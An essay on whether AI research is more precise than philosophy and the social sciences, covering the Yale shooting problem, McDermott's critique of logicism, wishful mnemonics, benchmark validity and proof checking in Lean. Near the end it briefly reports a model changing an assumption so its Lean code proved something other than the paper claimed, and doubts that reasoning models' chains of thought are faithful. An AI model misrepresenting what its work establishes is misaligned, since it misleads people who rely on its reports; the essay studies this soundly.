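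This helps explain why people building AI systems could dismiss criticism that looked devastating to a philosopher. If someone refutes the theory of rules that a program seems to be based on, the programmer may reply that nobody was committed to that theory, that it was a convenient way to get the program working, and that the next program will use something else.

That is a reasonable attitude to any single theory, but it makes the method itself very hard to criticise, because if every failure is a lesson learned by building things, it is hard to imagine a failure that would count against building things. Agre thought researchers could misread their troubles for a long time, because a program that doesn't work shows that something is wrong but not what. They might keep adjusting the program when the trouble was in how they thought about the task.

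Still, the researchers who believed in learning from precise mistakes could point to real examples, and one of the best came from a problem that sounds trivial.

### The frame problem

In the situation calculus of McCarthy and Hayes, each event turns one situation into another. The expression result(e, s) stands for the situation that comes about when event e happens in situation s. One can use it to write down what events do. For example, whoever wakes up is awake afterwards:

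awake(p, result(wake-up(p), s))

Hanks and McDermott (1986), in *Default Reasoning, Nonmonotonic Logics, and the Frame Problem*, use this rule to show how the problem arises. John wakes up and then eats breakfast. He is obviously still awake, but that doesn't follow from the rule, which covers only waking up. One could add a rule that people who are awake before breakfast are awake after it. But then one also needs rules that breakfast doesn't change the colour of the curtains or move the car out of the garage, and similar rules for everything else John might do in a morning.

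Rules like these are called frame axioms, and the frame problem is the difficulty of having to state so many of them. In a set of lecture slides, Brachman and Levesque (2005) put the number at roughly 2 × A × F, where A is the number of actions and F the number of kinds of fact. The 2 is there because the rules must cover both facts that stay true and facts that stay false. With 100 actions and 500 kinds of fact, that makes 100,000 rules, nearly all of them too obvious to mention. For example, Brachman and Levesque note that an object keeps its colour when someone opens a door or uses the phone.

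Everyone would rather have a single rule that things stay as they are unless something changes them. Such a rule is awkward to express in classical logic, because adding facts never takes a conclusion away. In everyday reasoning, new facts can do so. In another of Hanks and McDermott's examples, a student who usually meets an adviser on Thursdays expects to do so next Thursday, but stops expecting it after learning that the adviser will be out of town. Around 1980, AI researchers developed several "nonmonotonic" logics, in which new information can cancel an old conclusion.

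McCarthy's was called circumscription. Roughly, one picks a property and assumes that nothing has it except the things that must have it, given everything else one has stated. He proposed to deal with the frame problem by picking the property of being abnormal:

holds(f, s) ∧ ¬abnormal(f, e, s) → holds(f, result(e, s))

This means that if fact f holds in situation s, and (∧) event e is not abnormal with respect to f in that situation, then (→) f still holds after e. Circumscription adds that there are no more abnormalities than the facts require, so a few lines of logic seem to replace 100,000 frame axioms.

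### Load, wait, shoot

Steve Hanks and Drew McDermott, at Yale University, tried this rule on a story with three events. Someone loads a gun, waits for a while and then shoots a man, whom McCarthy's notes on the problem call Fred. The story became known as the Yale shooting problem. It needs just four axioms:

1. Fred is alive at the start.
2. The gun is loaded after someone loads it.
3. If someone shoots while the gun is loaded, Fred is dead afterwards, and the shot is abnormal with respect to his being alive.
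4. Facts persist through an event unless the event is abnormal with respect to them (the formula above).

None of the axioms gives waiting any effect. The gun should therefore still be loaded after the wait, and Fred should die.

Just before the shot, the gun is either loaded or not. If it is loaded, Fred dies by axiom 3, and the story contains one abnormality, the shot. If it isn't loaded, it must have become unloaded during the wait, since axiom 2 guarantees that it was loaded before. By axiom 4, this can happen only if the wait was abnormal with respect to the gun's being loaded. This version also contains only one abnormality, because the shot is now harmless and Fred can go on living without another.

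| | Fred dies | Fred survives |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | Fred alive | Fred alive |
| After loading | Fred alive, gun loaded | Fred alive, gun loaded |
| After waiting | Fred alive, gun loaded | Fred alive, gun not loaded |
| After shooting | Fred dead | Fred alive |
| What is abnormal | the shot ends Fred's life | the wait unloads the gun |

Logicians call each column a model, meaning a situation that satisfies all the axioms. A model is minimal if removing any of its abnormalities, without adding others, would violate the axioms. Both columns are minimal because each has only one of the two abnormalities in the table, and every model needs at least one of them. Circumscription permits only conclusions that are true in every minimal model, so all one can conclude about Fred's fate is that he ends up alive or dead.

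Hanks and McDermott showed that the same thing happens in two other nonmonotonic logics, one of which McDermott had helped to invent. It also happened when they represented time differently. Changing the notation did not help, which suggests that something was missing from the idea.

### Why the gap was hard to see in prose

"Things stay as they are unless something changes them" sounds complete in English. In a story where a gun is loaded, nothing much happens, and then someone fires it, a listener follows the events in order, so they have already concluded that the gun is still loaded before they hear about the shot.

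That listener has unknowingly used another principle, which is to take events in order and accept an abnormality only when an event forces one. Hanks and McDermott got the strange version of the story by working backwards. They assumed that Fred survived the shot, inferred that the gun wasn't loaded, and inferred from this that something had happened to it during the wait. The rule of minimising abnormalities doesn't favour either direction.

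Plain English can express the missing principle, which is to let abnormalities happen as late as possible. The AI researcher Yoav Shoham called this chronological minimality. But in prose it is easy to miss that the principle has been left out, because the writer and reader of the rule both know how guns and waiting work and fill the gap in the same way. A derivation can use only what is in the axioms, so the gap shows up as a conclusion that fails to follow.

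Researchers had written default rules in these logics for several years, and many assumed the logics would solve the frame problem. Hanks and McDermott complained that logicians studied the technical details while people with practical problems used the rules intuitively and hoped the logic would eventually support them. Even with the rules written in symbols, someone had to find the gap by choosing a simple story with an obvious ending and working out what followed. Philosophers use small made-up cases in much the same way.

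Philosophers had also studied this kind of reasoning first. They call it defeasible, because new information can defeat its conclusions. The survey *Defeasible Reasoning* traces the idea through work by Stephen Toulmin in 1958 and Roderick Chisholm in 1966, but reports that philosophers tended to look "only casually" at its logical structure. AI researchers who didn't know this work rediscovered the idea in the early 1980s, because they needed it for the frame problem. This is good evidence that philosophy was imprecise on this one topic, since philosophers had a sound idea but didn't work out its logic precisely. It also shows that AI researchers could have started from that idea if they had read more philosophy.

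According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on logic and AI, the use of logic in AI led to theories that would not have been possible without a community trying to build complete computational models of reasoning.

### Repairing the rule

McCarthy replied to an early version of the Yale result in *Notes on "Temporal Reasoning and Default Logics"* (January 1986). He agreed that it raised important problems for AI, but was surprised that Hanks and McDermott drew such general pessimism about logic from so little evidence. He thought different axioms might solve the problem, for example by treating causes as things one can refer to in the logic. To show that logic could not solve it, someone would have to find a general feature of the reasoning that no system based on logic could have.

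Other researchers produced many solutions. In *Temporal Projection and Explanation*, Andrew Baker and Matthew Ginsberg remarked on the "flurry of responses" and found it difficult to imagine what another could contribute, but they still proposed their own.

Hanks and McDermott were unimpressed by repairs that stayed within circumscription. Vladimir Lifschitz, a colleague of McCarthy's, had devised a version that lets whoever writes the axioms give priority to avoiding earlier abnormalities. This gives the right answer about Fred. But Hanks and McDermott objected that the priority was now the real theory, and that researchers had chosen it because they already knew what the answer should be. In their view, the circumscription axioms had become "hopefully harmless decorations to the actual theory". The priority was also right only for some stories. They noted that if several years went by between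 the wait and the shot, it would be reasonable to assume that the gun was no longer loaded.

In 1991 the logician Raymond Reiter published a repair that does not involve counting abnormalities. For each kind of fact, one lists every action that can make it true and every action that can make it false, and asserts that the lists are complete. The resulting formula is called a successor state axiom. Its general idea is that a fact holds after an action exactly when the action makes it true, or it held already and the action does not make it false. If loading is the only thing that makes the gun loaded, and unloading or firing it are the only things that make it not loaded, the axiom is:

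loaded(result(a, s)) ≡ a = load ∨ (loaded(s) ∧ a ≠ unload ∧ a ≠ shoot)

The sign ∨ means "or". Fred needs an axiom too. He is alive after an action exactly when he was alive before it and the action was not a shot from a loaded gun:

alive(result(a, s)) ≡ alive(s) ∧ ¬(a = shoot ∧ loaded(s))

Now run the story again. After the loading, the gun is loaded because a = load. Waiting is neither unloading nor shooting, and the gun was loaded before it, so the gun is still loaded. Fred is alive up to this point, since nobody has fired. The next action is a shot and the gun is loaded, so he is not alive afterwards. The version in which he survives has gone, because waiting is not on the list of actions that can make the gun stop being loaded. (One also has to state that waiting, unloading and shooting are different actions, which nobody would think of mentioning in English.)

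This approach needs about one axiom for each kind of fact, so the 100,000 rules in the earlier example become about 500, though some may be long. Reiter's title nevertheless describes it only as "A Simple Solution (Sometimes)". The method is harder to use when actions have indirect effects, as when moving a tray also moves the cups on it and whatever is in them. The lists also omit anything their writer didn't think of. If that includes somebody jamming a potato into the gun's barrel, the axioms still imply that Fred dies.

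The repair also leaves a practical difficulty. Thielscher (1999), in *From Situation Calculus to Fluent Calculus*, notes that successor state axioms solve the representational part of the frame problem but not the inferential part. After every action, a program may still have to work out that each of the many facts the action did not affect is unchanged.

Reiter's axiom does have one large advantage over the English rule. Anyone who thinks the conclusion about Fred is wrong can look at the lists and point to the missing action.

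### McDermott gives up on the logic programme

The Yale paper won a prize at the 1986 national AI conference, and a revised version, *Nonmonotonic logic and temporal projection* (1987), followed in a journal. In the same year McDermott went much further in an essay called "A Critique of Pure Reason", where he rejected the "logicist" programme in AI. Its supporters wanted to write down people's everyday knowledge in logic first, and work out later how programs would use it. McDermott had been a supporter himself, and Reichgelt (1987), in a review of the essay, lists him among the programme's adherents, along with McCarthy and Patrick Hayes.

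McDermott argued that the logicist programme makes sense only if a good deal of everyday thinking is deduction, or close to it. In deduction, true premises guarantee the conclusion, so if people mostly think that way, researchers can write down the premises, check what follows and ignore the details of any program. He thought that people mostly don't think deductively. Someone who works out how a soda cup came to be empty is guessing at a cause, and other causes remain possible. People also make plans without proving that they will succeed. He considered several defences of logicism, including the hope that nonmonotonic logic would cover what deduction could not, and found them unconvincing. He thought researchers had little choice but to start writing programs.

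McCarthy read the essay before publication and replied in *Notes on McDermott's Critique of Pure Reason* (1986). He agreed that the soda cup involves more than deduction, but maintained that deduction is still essential to the reasoning. He said his group had already found two ways to deal with Fred's death, and that McDermott might be lucky enough to find a harder problem that would take years. He called logic "the only game in town" and predicted that anyone who tried to replace it would end up reinventing most of it. But he conceded that nobody had managed to write down what people know separately from how they use it, because nobody had a general enough formalism. There were serious unsolved problems even with toy worlds.

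Bobrow and Stefik (1987) believed that logic had worse problems than McDermott admitted. In *Searching Beyond Reason*, they compared him to a child who has worked out that there is no Santa Claus but hopes somebody will find a flaw in the reasoning.

Doyle (1987), in *Logic, Rationality, and Rational Psychology*, largely agreed with McDermott about deduction but thought McDermott had given up too much along with it. Doyle argued that reasoning is something an agent does, so it depends on what the agent wants as well as what it believes. Almost any set of beliefs has countless consequences that are not worth working out, and two agents with the same beliefs could be "competent or comatose" depending on their motives. He still thought researchers could try to describe preferences and plans exactly before programming anything, as logicists had tried to do with beliefs.

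McDermott's change of mind is strong evidence against the logicist programme, since he had worked on it for years and regretted leaving it. But it is not evidence against formalisation in Agre's broad sense, which includes the programs McDermott wanted in place of axioms. Someone who equates exactness with logic would think McDermott had given up on exactness, but Agre would still have seen him as a typical AI researcher.

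Current language models can answer questions about stories like Fred's without anyone writing frame axioms or successor state axioms for them. They rely on patterns learned from large amounts of text. They cover far more everyday situations than the logicists formalised, but nobody can check their assumptions by reading a short list of axioms.

### How far the example goes

The Yale shooting problem supports the claim that formalising an idea can expose an error that intelligent people have missed for years. The persistence rule looked obviously right to the professionals who worked on it, but four axioms were enough to show that it was incomplete. After an experience like that, it is understandable to want to formalise other people's ideas too.

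Formal treatment isn't necessarily best for every subject. Hanks and McDermott could tell that something had gone wrong because everybody agrees about what should happen to Fred. They picked a problem about time partly because people have such strong intuitions about the right conclusions. When the logic gave a different answer, they trusted the intuition. Historians who disagree about why a revolution broke out have no such agreed answer to check axioms against. A historian who wrote out an explanation formally might still notice an overlooked assumption, but would have to go to the archives to find out whether it was true.

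Even in subjects with excellent formal theories, someone has to decide when to use them. In his notes on McDermott's essay, McCarthy gave the example of a person with a barometer, a watch and a tall building, who can drop the barometer from the top, time its fall and calculate the height from the formula s = ½gt². The person needs common sense to see that this formula is relevant and to know what to do with the watch. McCarthy described physics as sometimes providing "an island in the sea of common sense". He hoped to formalise common sense as well, and expected this to take years of work and probably "a touch of genius".

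## Is the language of AI itself precise?

Programmers have to write code exactly, but they can describe what it does in any words they like. Agre noticed that AI researchers usually described it in intentional vocabulary, and he argued that their technical terms therefore have two meanings, a formal one fixed by a definition in mathematics or code and an everyday one. Researchers need the everyday meaning too, because a program that "plans" a shopping trip sounds like an achievement, while one that "glorps" a shopping trip would impress nobody, however carefully "glorp" had been defined.

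If Agre is right, the people who called other fields vague used a vague vocabulary themselves, and found this hard to see because the vocabulary looked formal.

### Two meanings of "planning"

The classic formal account of planning comes from STRIPS, a program that Richard Fikes and Nils Nilsson described in 1971. In the simplified version that textbooks use, a state is a set of facts. An operator is an action with preconditions, which must be in the state before anyone can take the action, and effects, which are the facts it adds and deletes. Posting a letter needs two operators:

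| Operator | Preconditions | Adds | Deletes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk to the postbox | at home | at the postbox | at home |
| Post the letter | at the postbox, holding the letter | letter posted | holding the letter |

In symbols, one can apply operator o in state s if pre(o) ⊆ s, meaning that all its preconditions are in s. The new state is

(s − del(o)) ∪ add(o)

which is the old state without the deleted facts and with the added ones. Everything else stays as it was, so nobody has to write frame axioms.

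A plan is a sequence of operators that can be applied in order and ends in a state containing the goal, so anyone can check whether a given sequence is a plan. Suppose we start with {at home, holding the letter} and the goal is {letter posted}. Walking gives {at the postbox, holding the letter}, and posting then gives {at the postbox, letter posted}, which contains the goal. The reverse order isn't a plan, because posting requires "at the postbox", which is missing from the starting state.

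The psychologists George Miller, Eugene Galanter and Karl Pribram had used the word "plan" much more broadly in *Plans and the Structure of Behavior* (1960), which Agre regarded as the field's original textbook on how to talk about planning. They defined a Plan as "any hierarchical process in the organism" that can control the order of a sequence of operations, but they did not define "process". In some passages a Plan is a simple feedback loop, and in others it is a tree, like the diagrams linguists draw of a sentence's grammar. Most AI researchers adopted the tree version and treated a plan as a data structure that works much like a program.

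A researcher might claim that people act by making plans in the STRIPS sense, and a woman might object that she posted a letter this morning without one. It had been in her bag for days, she went out for bread, and she happened to notice a postbox. This is a good counterexample to the narrow claim that people work out the sequence of their actions beforehand. But the researcher can reply that she took the letter out of her bag before putting it in the slot, so some process must have controlled the order, and that process is a Plan by definition. The researcher has then defended only the broad claim that some process controls the order of people's actions, which the woman never denied, but can go back to writing programs that search for sequences of operators as if the narrow claim had survived her objection.

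This is why Agre found it so hard to get AI researchers to consider that people might not conduct their lives by planning. To them it sounded like a return to behaviourism. And if someone built a program on different principles, a colleague could always point out that it, too, could be described as executing plans, and conclude that it was nothing new.

Agre used the term "technical schema" for a set of everyday words joined to a family of technical methods. "Knowledge" and "model" are examples. AI researchers could describe any lasting skill as a kind of knowledge. He thought they did not notice how vague these words were when applied to human life, because each had several exact definitions when applied to programs.

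Agre's evidence is again mostly his own experience, and later events only partly support his account. In the late 1980s AI researchers took up programs that improvise, and by 1997 Agre counted this as an established approach, so the idea can't have been quite as unthinkable as he suggests. On the other hand, one common name for the new approach was "reactive planning", which shows how broadly researchers could use the word "planning".

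### Wishful mnemonics

Drew McDermott had made a related complaint in "Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity" (1976), ten years before the Yale shooting problem. He criticised what he called wishful mnemonics, names for parts of a program that describe the mental abilities the programmer hopes those parts have. Melanie Mitchell revived the phrase in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021) and quoted his main example, a researcher who calls the main loop of a program UNDERSTAND. McDermott wrote that this researcher is "(until proven innocent) merely begging the question", and may mislead a lot of people, "most prominently himself".

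He proposed a test. Rename the loop G0034, and see whether you can still convince anyone that it implements some part of understanding.

The same test works on the facts in a program's memory. IS-A(HAPPINESS, STATE-OF-MIND) looks like a small piece of knowledge about happiness. McDermott observed that the claim "looks much more dubious" if one renames STATE-OF-MIND as G1073. The essay *Truly Part Of You* replaces every name, which leaves G1071(G1072, G1073), and nobody could tell whether this is about happiness, apples or hamburgers.

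If we apply this to the letter example and rename the four facts in the table G1 to G4, a planning program will still find the two operators that lead from the starting state to the goal. Its ability to search for a sequence is real, and researchers can study and improve it. But the program no longer seems to know anything about letters and postboxes, because the reader was supplying that knowledge.

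The test can be too harsh if one looks only at the symbols. A thermostat's TEMPERATURE variable would still follow the temperature of the room if a programmer renamed it, because a sensor sets its value. McDermott's researcher can likewise defend the original name by showing what G0034 does.

McDermott wanted AI to be more rigorous, but he did not think philosophers or anyone else had done better. He expected people who inspected other fields to find faults just as bad.

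The habit has outlived the programs he criticised. A 2021 workshop report, *Foundations of Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems*, gives Mitchell's example of a program that extracts information from texts. It is natural to say that the program is "reading", and then to assume that it does something close to what people do when they read. Ibrahim and Cheng (2025), in *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, analysed hundreds of thousands of research articles and found that such human terms were common and becoming more so in work on language models. They accept that the terms are often useful. But much as Agre did about planning, they worry that researchers also absorb the assumptions behind the terms, for example that a model has to reason in natural language, and so neglect other possibilities.

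### Theorems that don't support the claim

Mathematics can make the language of AI less precise, even though a theorem is harder to stretch than a word. In *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, the machine learning researchers Lipton and Steinhardt (2018) complained of "mathiness", a term the economist Paul Romer had used against his own field. They meant mixing formal and informal claims without making clear how the two are related. Vague definitions can then hide problems in the theory, and equations can make a weak argument look deep. Lipton recalled that early in his PhD an experienced colleague told him a paper needed more equations. The colleague was explaining how reviewers behave, not defending it.

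Lipton and Steinhardt's best-known example is the paper that introduced Adam, a method for adjusting the numbers inside a neural network during training. The paper's main claim was that Adam works well in practice, including on neural networks. It also contained a convergence theorem that covers only convex problems, where the error forms something like a bowl and going downhill always leads towards the lowest error. The error of a neural network has a far more complicated shape, with many separate valleys. Even a correct theorem about convex problems would not have shown that Adam trains neural networks well, and they called the theorem "perhaps unnecessary" in such a paper.

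The proof also turned out to be wrong. People kept using Adam, which was reasonable because the real evidence for it came from experiments.

Steinhardt gave one of his own papers as another example. It discussed "staged strong Doeblin chains", which he admitted had limited relevance to the proposed algorithm but might make the paper look deeper.

Some claims are harder to classify. One paper on why neural networks are difficult to train cited a result from physics and stated that in high dimensions the error at every local minimum (the bottom of one valley) is probably almost as low as at the global minimum (the lowest point anywhere). This looks like a theorem, but it could mean that the gap between the two errors vanishes as dimensions increase, or merely that the gap is small for typical values. Lipton and Steinhardt thought the claim partly meant the second, but could not be sure.

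They chose these examples deliberately, mostly from their own work and that of researchers they admired, and they only speculated that the problem was growing. So their paper shows that mathiness occurred in good work, but not how common it was.

They also noticed that "reading comprehension", once one of AI's grand challenges, had come to mean making accurate predictions on particular datasets. A study they cite examined one such dataset of questions about news articles and found that 73% could be answered from a single sentence, while only 2% required several. The rest were ambiguous or faulty. A program's score on those questions is exact, but it isn't clear that it measures reading comprehension.

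### What a score measures

Psychologists discuss this problem in terms of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the concept it is supposed to measure. They developed the idea in the 1950s for things like personality, which nobody can observe directly and compare with the test result.

Construct validity matters a good deal for current AI, because researchers compare language models mainly through benchmarks. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed how well benchmark papers deal with it. They searched the titles and abstracts of 46,114 articles from six leading conferences for keywords, then had a language model screen the 2,189 matches. Twenty-nine expert reviewers read the articles that passed and kept 445, each presenting a new or substantially changed benchmark.

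Of these, 78.2% defined what they were trying to measure. The reviewers judged 47.8% of the definitions to be contested, because the concept (such as "harmlessness") has many possible definitions or no clear one. The same figure appears elsewhere in the review as a share of all the benchmarks. Only 53.4% of the papers gave evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to, and 16.0% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare models.

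Some benchmarks take their questions from a mathematics competition that bans calculators, so the questions use numbers that are easy to work with by hand. You therefore can't infer from a high score how the model will do with awkward numbers.

The percentages are less precise than their decimal places imply. Two people reviewed a sample of 46 papers, and their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies release without submitting them to a conference.

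A more direct test is whether benchmarks behave as their names imply. Two benchmarks that measure reasoning should rank models in a similar order, and their rankings should differ more from those of a benchmark for something else. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, tested this with 53 models and 56 benchmarks, 48 of which were usable. Benchmarks for "reasoning" agreed with benchmarks for "knowledge" about as well as they agreed with each other. Safety benchmarks with the same label, such as "refusal", often agreed only weakly. The scoring method, for instance whether a language model marked the answers, was a better predictor of which benchmarks gave similar results than the concept they were meant to measure.

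One question in a benchmark meant to detect bias says that Maria and John often go to the gym together, and asks which of them is strong. The right answer is that one can't tell. A biased model might answer "John", but so might a model that reasons badly. Models' accuracy on this benchmark tracked their reasoning scores more closely than it tracked their scores on other tests of bias.

These correlations do not prove that the tests measure the same thing. Children's shoe sizes and vocabularies are correlated too, because both increase with age. Similarly, better models may be better at most things, and Desai and colleagues acknowledge that they did not remove this effect. They also point out that a concept like safety may have several sides, in which case two good tests of it could disagree. Still, anyone who reports a "reasoning" score as distinct from a "knowledge" score now needs to explain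 how the two differ.

### Borrowing from the social sciences

Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) argued in *Position* that evaluating generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images and the like, is a social science measurement problem. This conclusion would have surprised the people Agre used to argue with. Social scientists have spent over fifty years measuring abstract things that people define differently, such as ideology and democracy, and have worked out a procedure for it. Many of the people recommending this procedure to machine learning researchers are machine learning researchers themselves.

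The procedure distinguishes four levels. Take mathematical reasoning:

1. The background concept is everything that people mean by "mathematical reasoning".
2. The systematized concept is one explicit definition, which connects the idea to something observable. One might choose the share of a model's steps that follow from earlier steps.
3. The measurement instrument is the set of problems together with the rules for marking them.
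4. The measurements are the scores.

Wallach and colleagues found that machine learning researchers often appear to jump from the first level to the third. The benchmark MATH starts from "problem-solving abilities", and FrontierMath starts from what AI might contribute to mathematical research, yet both are used as evidence about mathematical reasoning. If a model does well on one and badly on the other, it is hard to tell whether the two rest on different definitions of reasoning or one of them measures it badly. A written definition lets people argue about the definition separately from the instrument, and people who can't read the code can join the argument about the definition.

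They answer several objections they had heard in conversation. One was that current evaluations "kind of work" and everyone uses them. They reply that this is no longer enough because AI systems are now used in so many real settings. Another was that evaluating AI isn't social science. They reply that these systems do human tasks among people, so many of the concepts involved are social.

The second reply is weaker for narrow claims. A company can test whether a model can fix the bugs in its software by giving it those bugs, without a theory of reasoning. But people who publish benchmarks usually want to make broader claims. Writing down a definition also won't make everyone accept it. Social scientists still disagree about what democracy is, but the procedure gives them a way to find out what the disagreement is about.

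### Do reasoning models reason?

"Reasoning" is now in much the same position as "planning" was. Developers train "reasoning models" to write out a long series of intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This helps the models get more answers right, but people disagree about whether it counts as reasoning.

In Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), an exasperated journalist who had followed the argument from late 2025 into 2026 wondered whether AI reasoning could "somehow be both BS and not at the same time". The journalist eventually borrowed McDermott's term to call the vocabulary "wishful mnemonics all the way down". The experts consulted included Pavel Izmailov, a New York University professor who also works with Anthropic's reasoning team. According to an NYU summary of the same title, he thought the chances were "not very high"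 that the training gives models an incentive to write faithful chains of thought, meaning ones that reflect how the model reached its answer.

The answer to the journalist's question depends on the sense of "reasoning", so both sides can be right. In the narrow sense, a model reasons if it writes intermediate steps that improve its answers, and these models plainly do. In the everyday sense, someone reasons if they reach a conclusion because of the reasons they give, and Izmailov doubts that the models do this.

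The difference matters to anyone who reads a chain of thought to find out why a model recommended a treatment. It matters less for a mathematical proof, because a reader can check the finished proof without knowing how the model produced it.

### What a proof checker can't check

Programs called proof assistants do this checking by testing every step of a proof against fixed rules. The one that most mathematicians use is Lean, and its language is as precise as any.

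Coretto (2026), in *Statistical Theory in the Age of Machine-Assisted Mathematics*, used Lean to write out five classical results in statistics. Statisticians often justify a step with a phrase like "under the usual regularity conditions". Lean doesn't accept such phrases, so Coretto had to state each condition and attach it to the step that needs it. Of the 32 conditions with mathematical content, the published sources stated 22 and assumed 9 without stating them. The last was a difficulty that none of the sources for that case had pointed out.

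It concerns the law of large numbers, which guarantees that an average over more and more data settles down to its expected value. The law applies to each fixed value of the parameter that the statistician wants to estimate. But a standard proof uses it at a value that depends on the data, and which therefore moves as the data come in. This can go wrong, as a simple example shows. For each whole number n, let

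fₙ(θ) = 1 if θ = 1/n, and 0 otherwise.

For any fixed θ, fₙ(θ) is 1 for at most one n, so it converges to 0 as n grows. But if θ changes with n so that θ = 1/n, then fₙ(θ) is 1 for every n.

The theorem is still true as the statistics books state it, with an extra condition that makes the step valid, roughly that the averages converge together across a whole range of values. The phrase "by the law of large numbers" omits this condition. As with the Yale shooting problem, readers who knew the subject had been supplying what was missing without noticing.

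Coretto also made a mistake that Lean did not catch. One of the five results is about the LASSO, a method for picking out the few variables that matter from a very large number, p. The theory needs the chance of a certain kind of failure to be small when p is large. An early draft stated that, for a given p, there is some constant c such that this chance is at most c/p. This is always true, because with 1,000 variables one can choose c = 1,000, which makes the limit 1, and no probability exceeds 1. The useful version fixes c before p is chosen. If c is 2, the chance of failure with 1,000 variables is at most 0.002.

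The draft compiled, though Lean flagged that Coretto had assumed this statement and a similar one without yet proving them. Both statements are true, so proofs would also have passed, but the statements have almost no content.

Coretto concludes that only a human can check whether a statement has any content. Lean checks a proof against a formal statement, but nothing in the file records what the author meant by that statement, so somebody has to read it and compare it with the intended claim. This shows that Lean can't make the comparison, but not that an AI system couldn't. The cases Coretto collects suggest that one shouldn't rely on AI for this yet. In a project on statistical learning theory, AI agents repeatedly checked three faulty statements and missed the faults, until a human found counterexamples. In another project, a model changed an assumption, so the code proved something other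 than what the paper claimed, and Lean accepted it.

The same question came up over a major 2026 result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. In September an OpenAI system proved that solutions to these equations can blow up in finite time under a smooth external force. OpenAI released a version in Lean along with the paper. According to Coretto, critics then argued that the theorem in Lean establishes less than the paper claims, a dispute that running the checker again cannot settle.

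### In defence of loose words

AI researchers have a good reply to much of this, and Agre supplied part of it himself. He thought loose words allowed researchers to apply methods developed for one problem to others. Suppose that people who write story-telling programs find that an early choice often makes a later one impossible, and develop methods for going back and choosing again. Someone who describes engineering design as a series of choices can then try the same methods there, and perhaps in medical diagnosis or planning a shopping trip. Later researchers may turn the methods into general algorithms and study them mathematically. None of this would happen if "choice" had an exact definition that applied only to stories. Agre added that the designer often has to make "some wildly unreasonable assumptions" to fit the method to the new problem, usually without realising it.

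Young sciences also need words for things they don't yet understand. Biologists talked about genes for decades before anyone knew what genes were made of. Lipton and Steinhardt allow that a word with many meanings can be useful as an aspiration, and they think "artificial intelligence" is a good name for a university department, but they object to such words in technical arguments. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly accepts human terms as shorthand, as long as authors are explicit about the terms' scope and don't slip from comparing what systems do into making claims about their underlying capacities.

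This is a convincing defence of AI research, but it weakens the claim that imprecise language holds philosophy and the social sciences back. If AI made progress with a vague vocabulary, vagueness alone can't explain why philosophy or sociology supposedly made none.

Someone who still thinks philosophy and the social sciences are vague could answer that AI's loose words are attached to something exact. A researcher may use "planning" loosely in conversation, but the underlying program either finds the sequence of operators or doesn't. On this view, philosophers have only the loose words. This answer has some merit. Biologists could be vague about what genes were because they were exact about the proportions of traits to expect among offspring, and so could find out that they were wrong.

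But the program is exact about operators and facts, while AI researchers also wanted to make claims about planning, understanding and reasoning. For those claims, the words must also accurately describe what the program does. The work on benchmarks suggests that this link between word and program is often the weakest part, and the best procedure Wallach and colleagues could find for strengthening it came from the social sciences.

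## Are philosophy and the social sciences as vague as the diagnosis says?

People who call a field imprecise may mean that its terms are unclear, that its theories make no definite predictions, that its members can't agree on how to test claims, or that they never settle their disputes. A field can have one of these faults without the others. Astrologers can calculate the position of Mars at a person's birth to a fraction of a degree, but they make only vague predictions, such as that the person will have a challenging week. Philosophers sometimes understand each other perfectly and still disagree for decades.

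If the imprecision diagnosis is right, all four faults come from a lack of exact methods and should disappear from a field that adopts such methods. Psychology and economics are useful tests of this, because many psychologists want to formalise their theories and economists did so long ago.

### Unclear terms

Some of the harshest critics of psychology are psychologists and philosophers who work on it. *The Theory Crisis in Psychology* (Eronen and Bringmann, 2021) gives the example of ego depletion, the idea that self-control runs out with use. In a typical experiment, people who have just resisted a plate of cookies do worse on a difficult puzzle. Hundreds of studies seemed to support the idea, yet researchers never clearly defined "self-control", and often used it for almost any control over thoughts, feelings or actions. The article also cites a 1996 review that found more than 30 concepts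 related to perceived control alone, and notes that two people can both have major depression without sharing any symptoms.

The complaint of vagueness is fair about a good deal of psychology, but psychologists don't necessarily need mathematics to fix it. Eronen and Bringmann observe that Darwin stated his theory of evolution in words, with well-defined concepts, while people who study "memes" (ideas that spread from person to person) have built mathematical models without clearly defining a meme.

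One of the best examples of exactness without mathematics comes from sociology. In 1974 Harvey Sacks, Emanuel Schegloff and Gail Jefferson published "A Simplest Systematics for the Organization of Turn-Taking for Conversation". They had studied recordings of ordinary talk and wanted to know how people manage to speak one at a time, with few long gaps, when nobody has decided the order in advance. They proposed that a speaker's turn contains points where it could be complete, such as the end of a sentence, and that these rules apply at each such point:

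1. If the speaker has selected someone to go next, for example by asking them a question, that person has the right and the duty to speak.
2. If not, anyone else may start, and whoever starts first gets the turn.
3. If nobody does, the speaker may carry on, and the rules apply again at the next such point.

Suppose Ann asks Bob whether he locked the door, while Cara is also in the room. If nobody speaks for two seconds, everyone attributes the silence to Bob and may suspect that the door is unlocked. If Ann had only remarked that it was getting late, they wouldn't have attributed the silence to anyone. Anyone with a recording can also check the rules' implication that people tend to talk over each other at points where a turn could have ended but didn't, as when Ann adds "Bob" to the end of her question just as he starts to answer.

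These rules are specific enough to be wrong, and they were not obvious before someone wrote them down. They are not a calculus, because someone has to judge where a turn could be complete, which depends on grammar, intonation and what the people are doing. The formula for a clear block is also specific but depends on judgement, because it works only once somebody has decided what "on" means.

Agre came to think that phenomenology, the branch of philosophy that describes experience as people live it, was precise in yet another way. A description can be more or less faithful, whereas a formal argument with a gap in it fails entirely. He found Martin Heidegger's *Being and Time* impenetrable while he still read every text as the description of a mechanism. When he learned to read such books as descriptions of what ordinary activity is like, he understood intellectually that they were precise,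 but for a long time he couldn't feel it.

He had been practising something similar, writing down episodes from his daily life for a couple of years in as much detail as he could. In one, the silverware kept sliding towards the garbage disposal while he washed the dishes. He called small recurring troubles like this "hassles", and once he had described one he began noticing others like it. A good description lets people notice things they had overlooked. But if two careful people describe the same experience differently, it is hard to say how they should settle the disagreement, which is a real disadvantage compared with the rules for taking turns.

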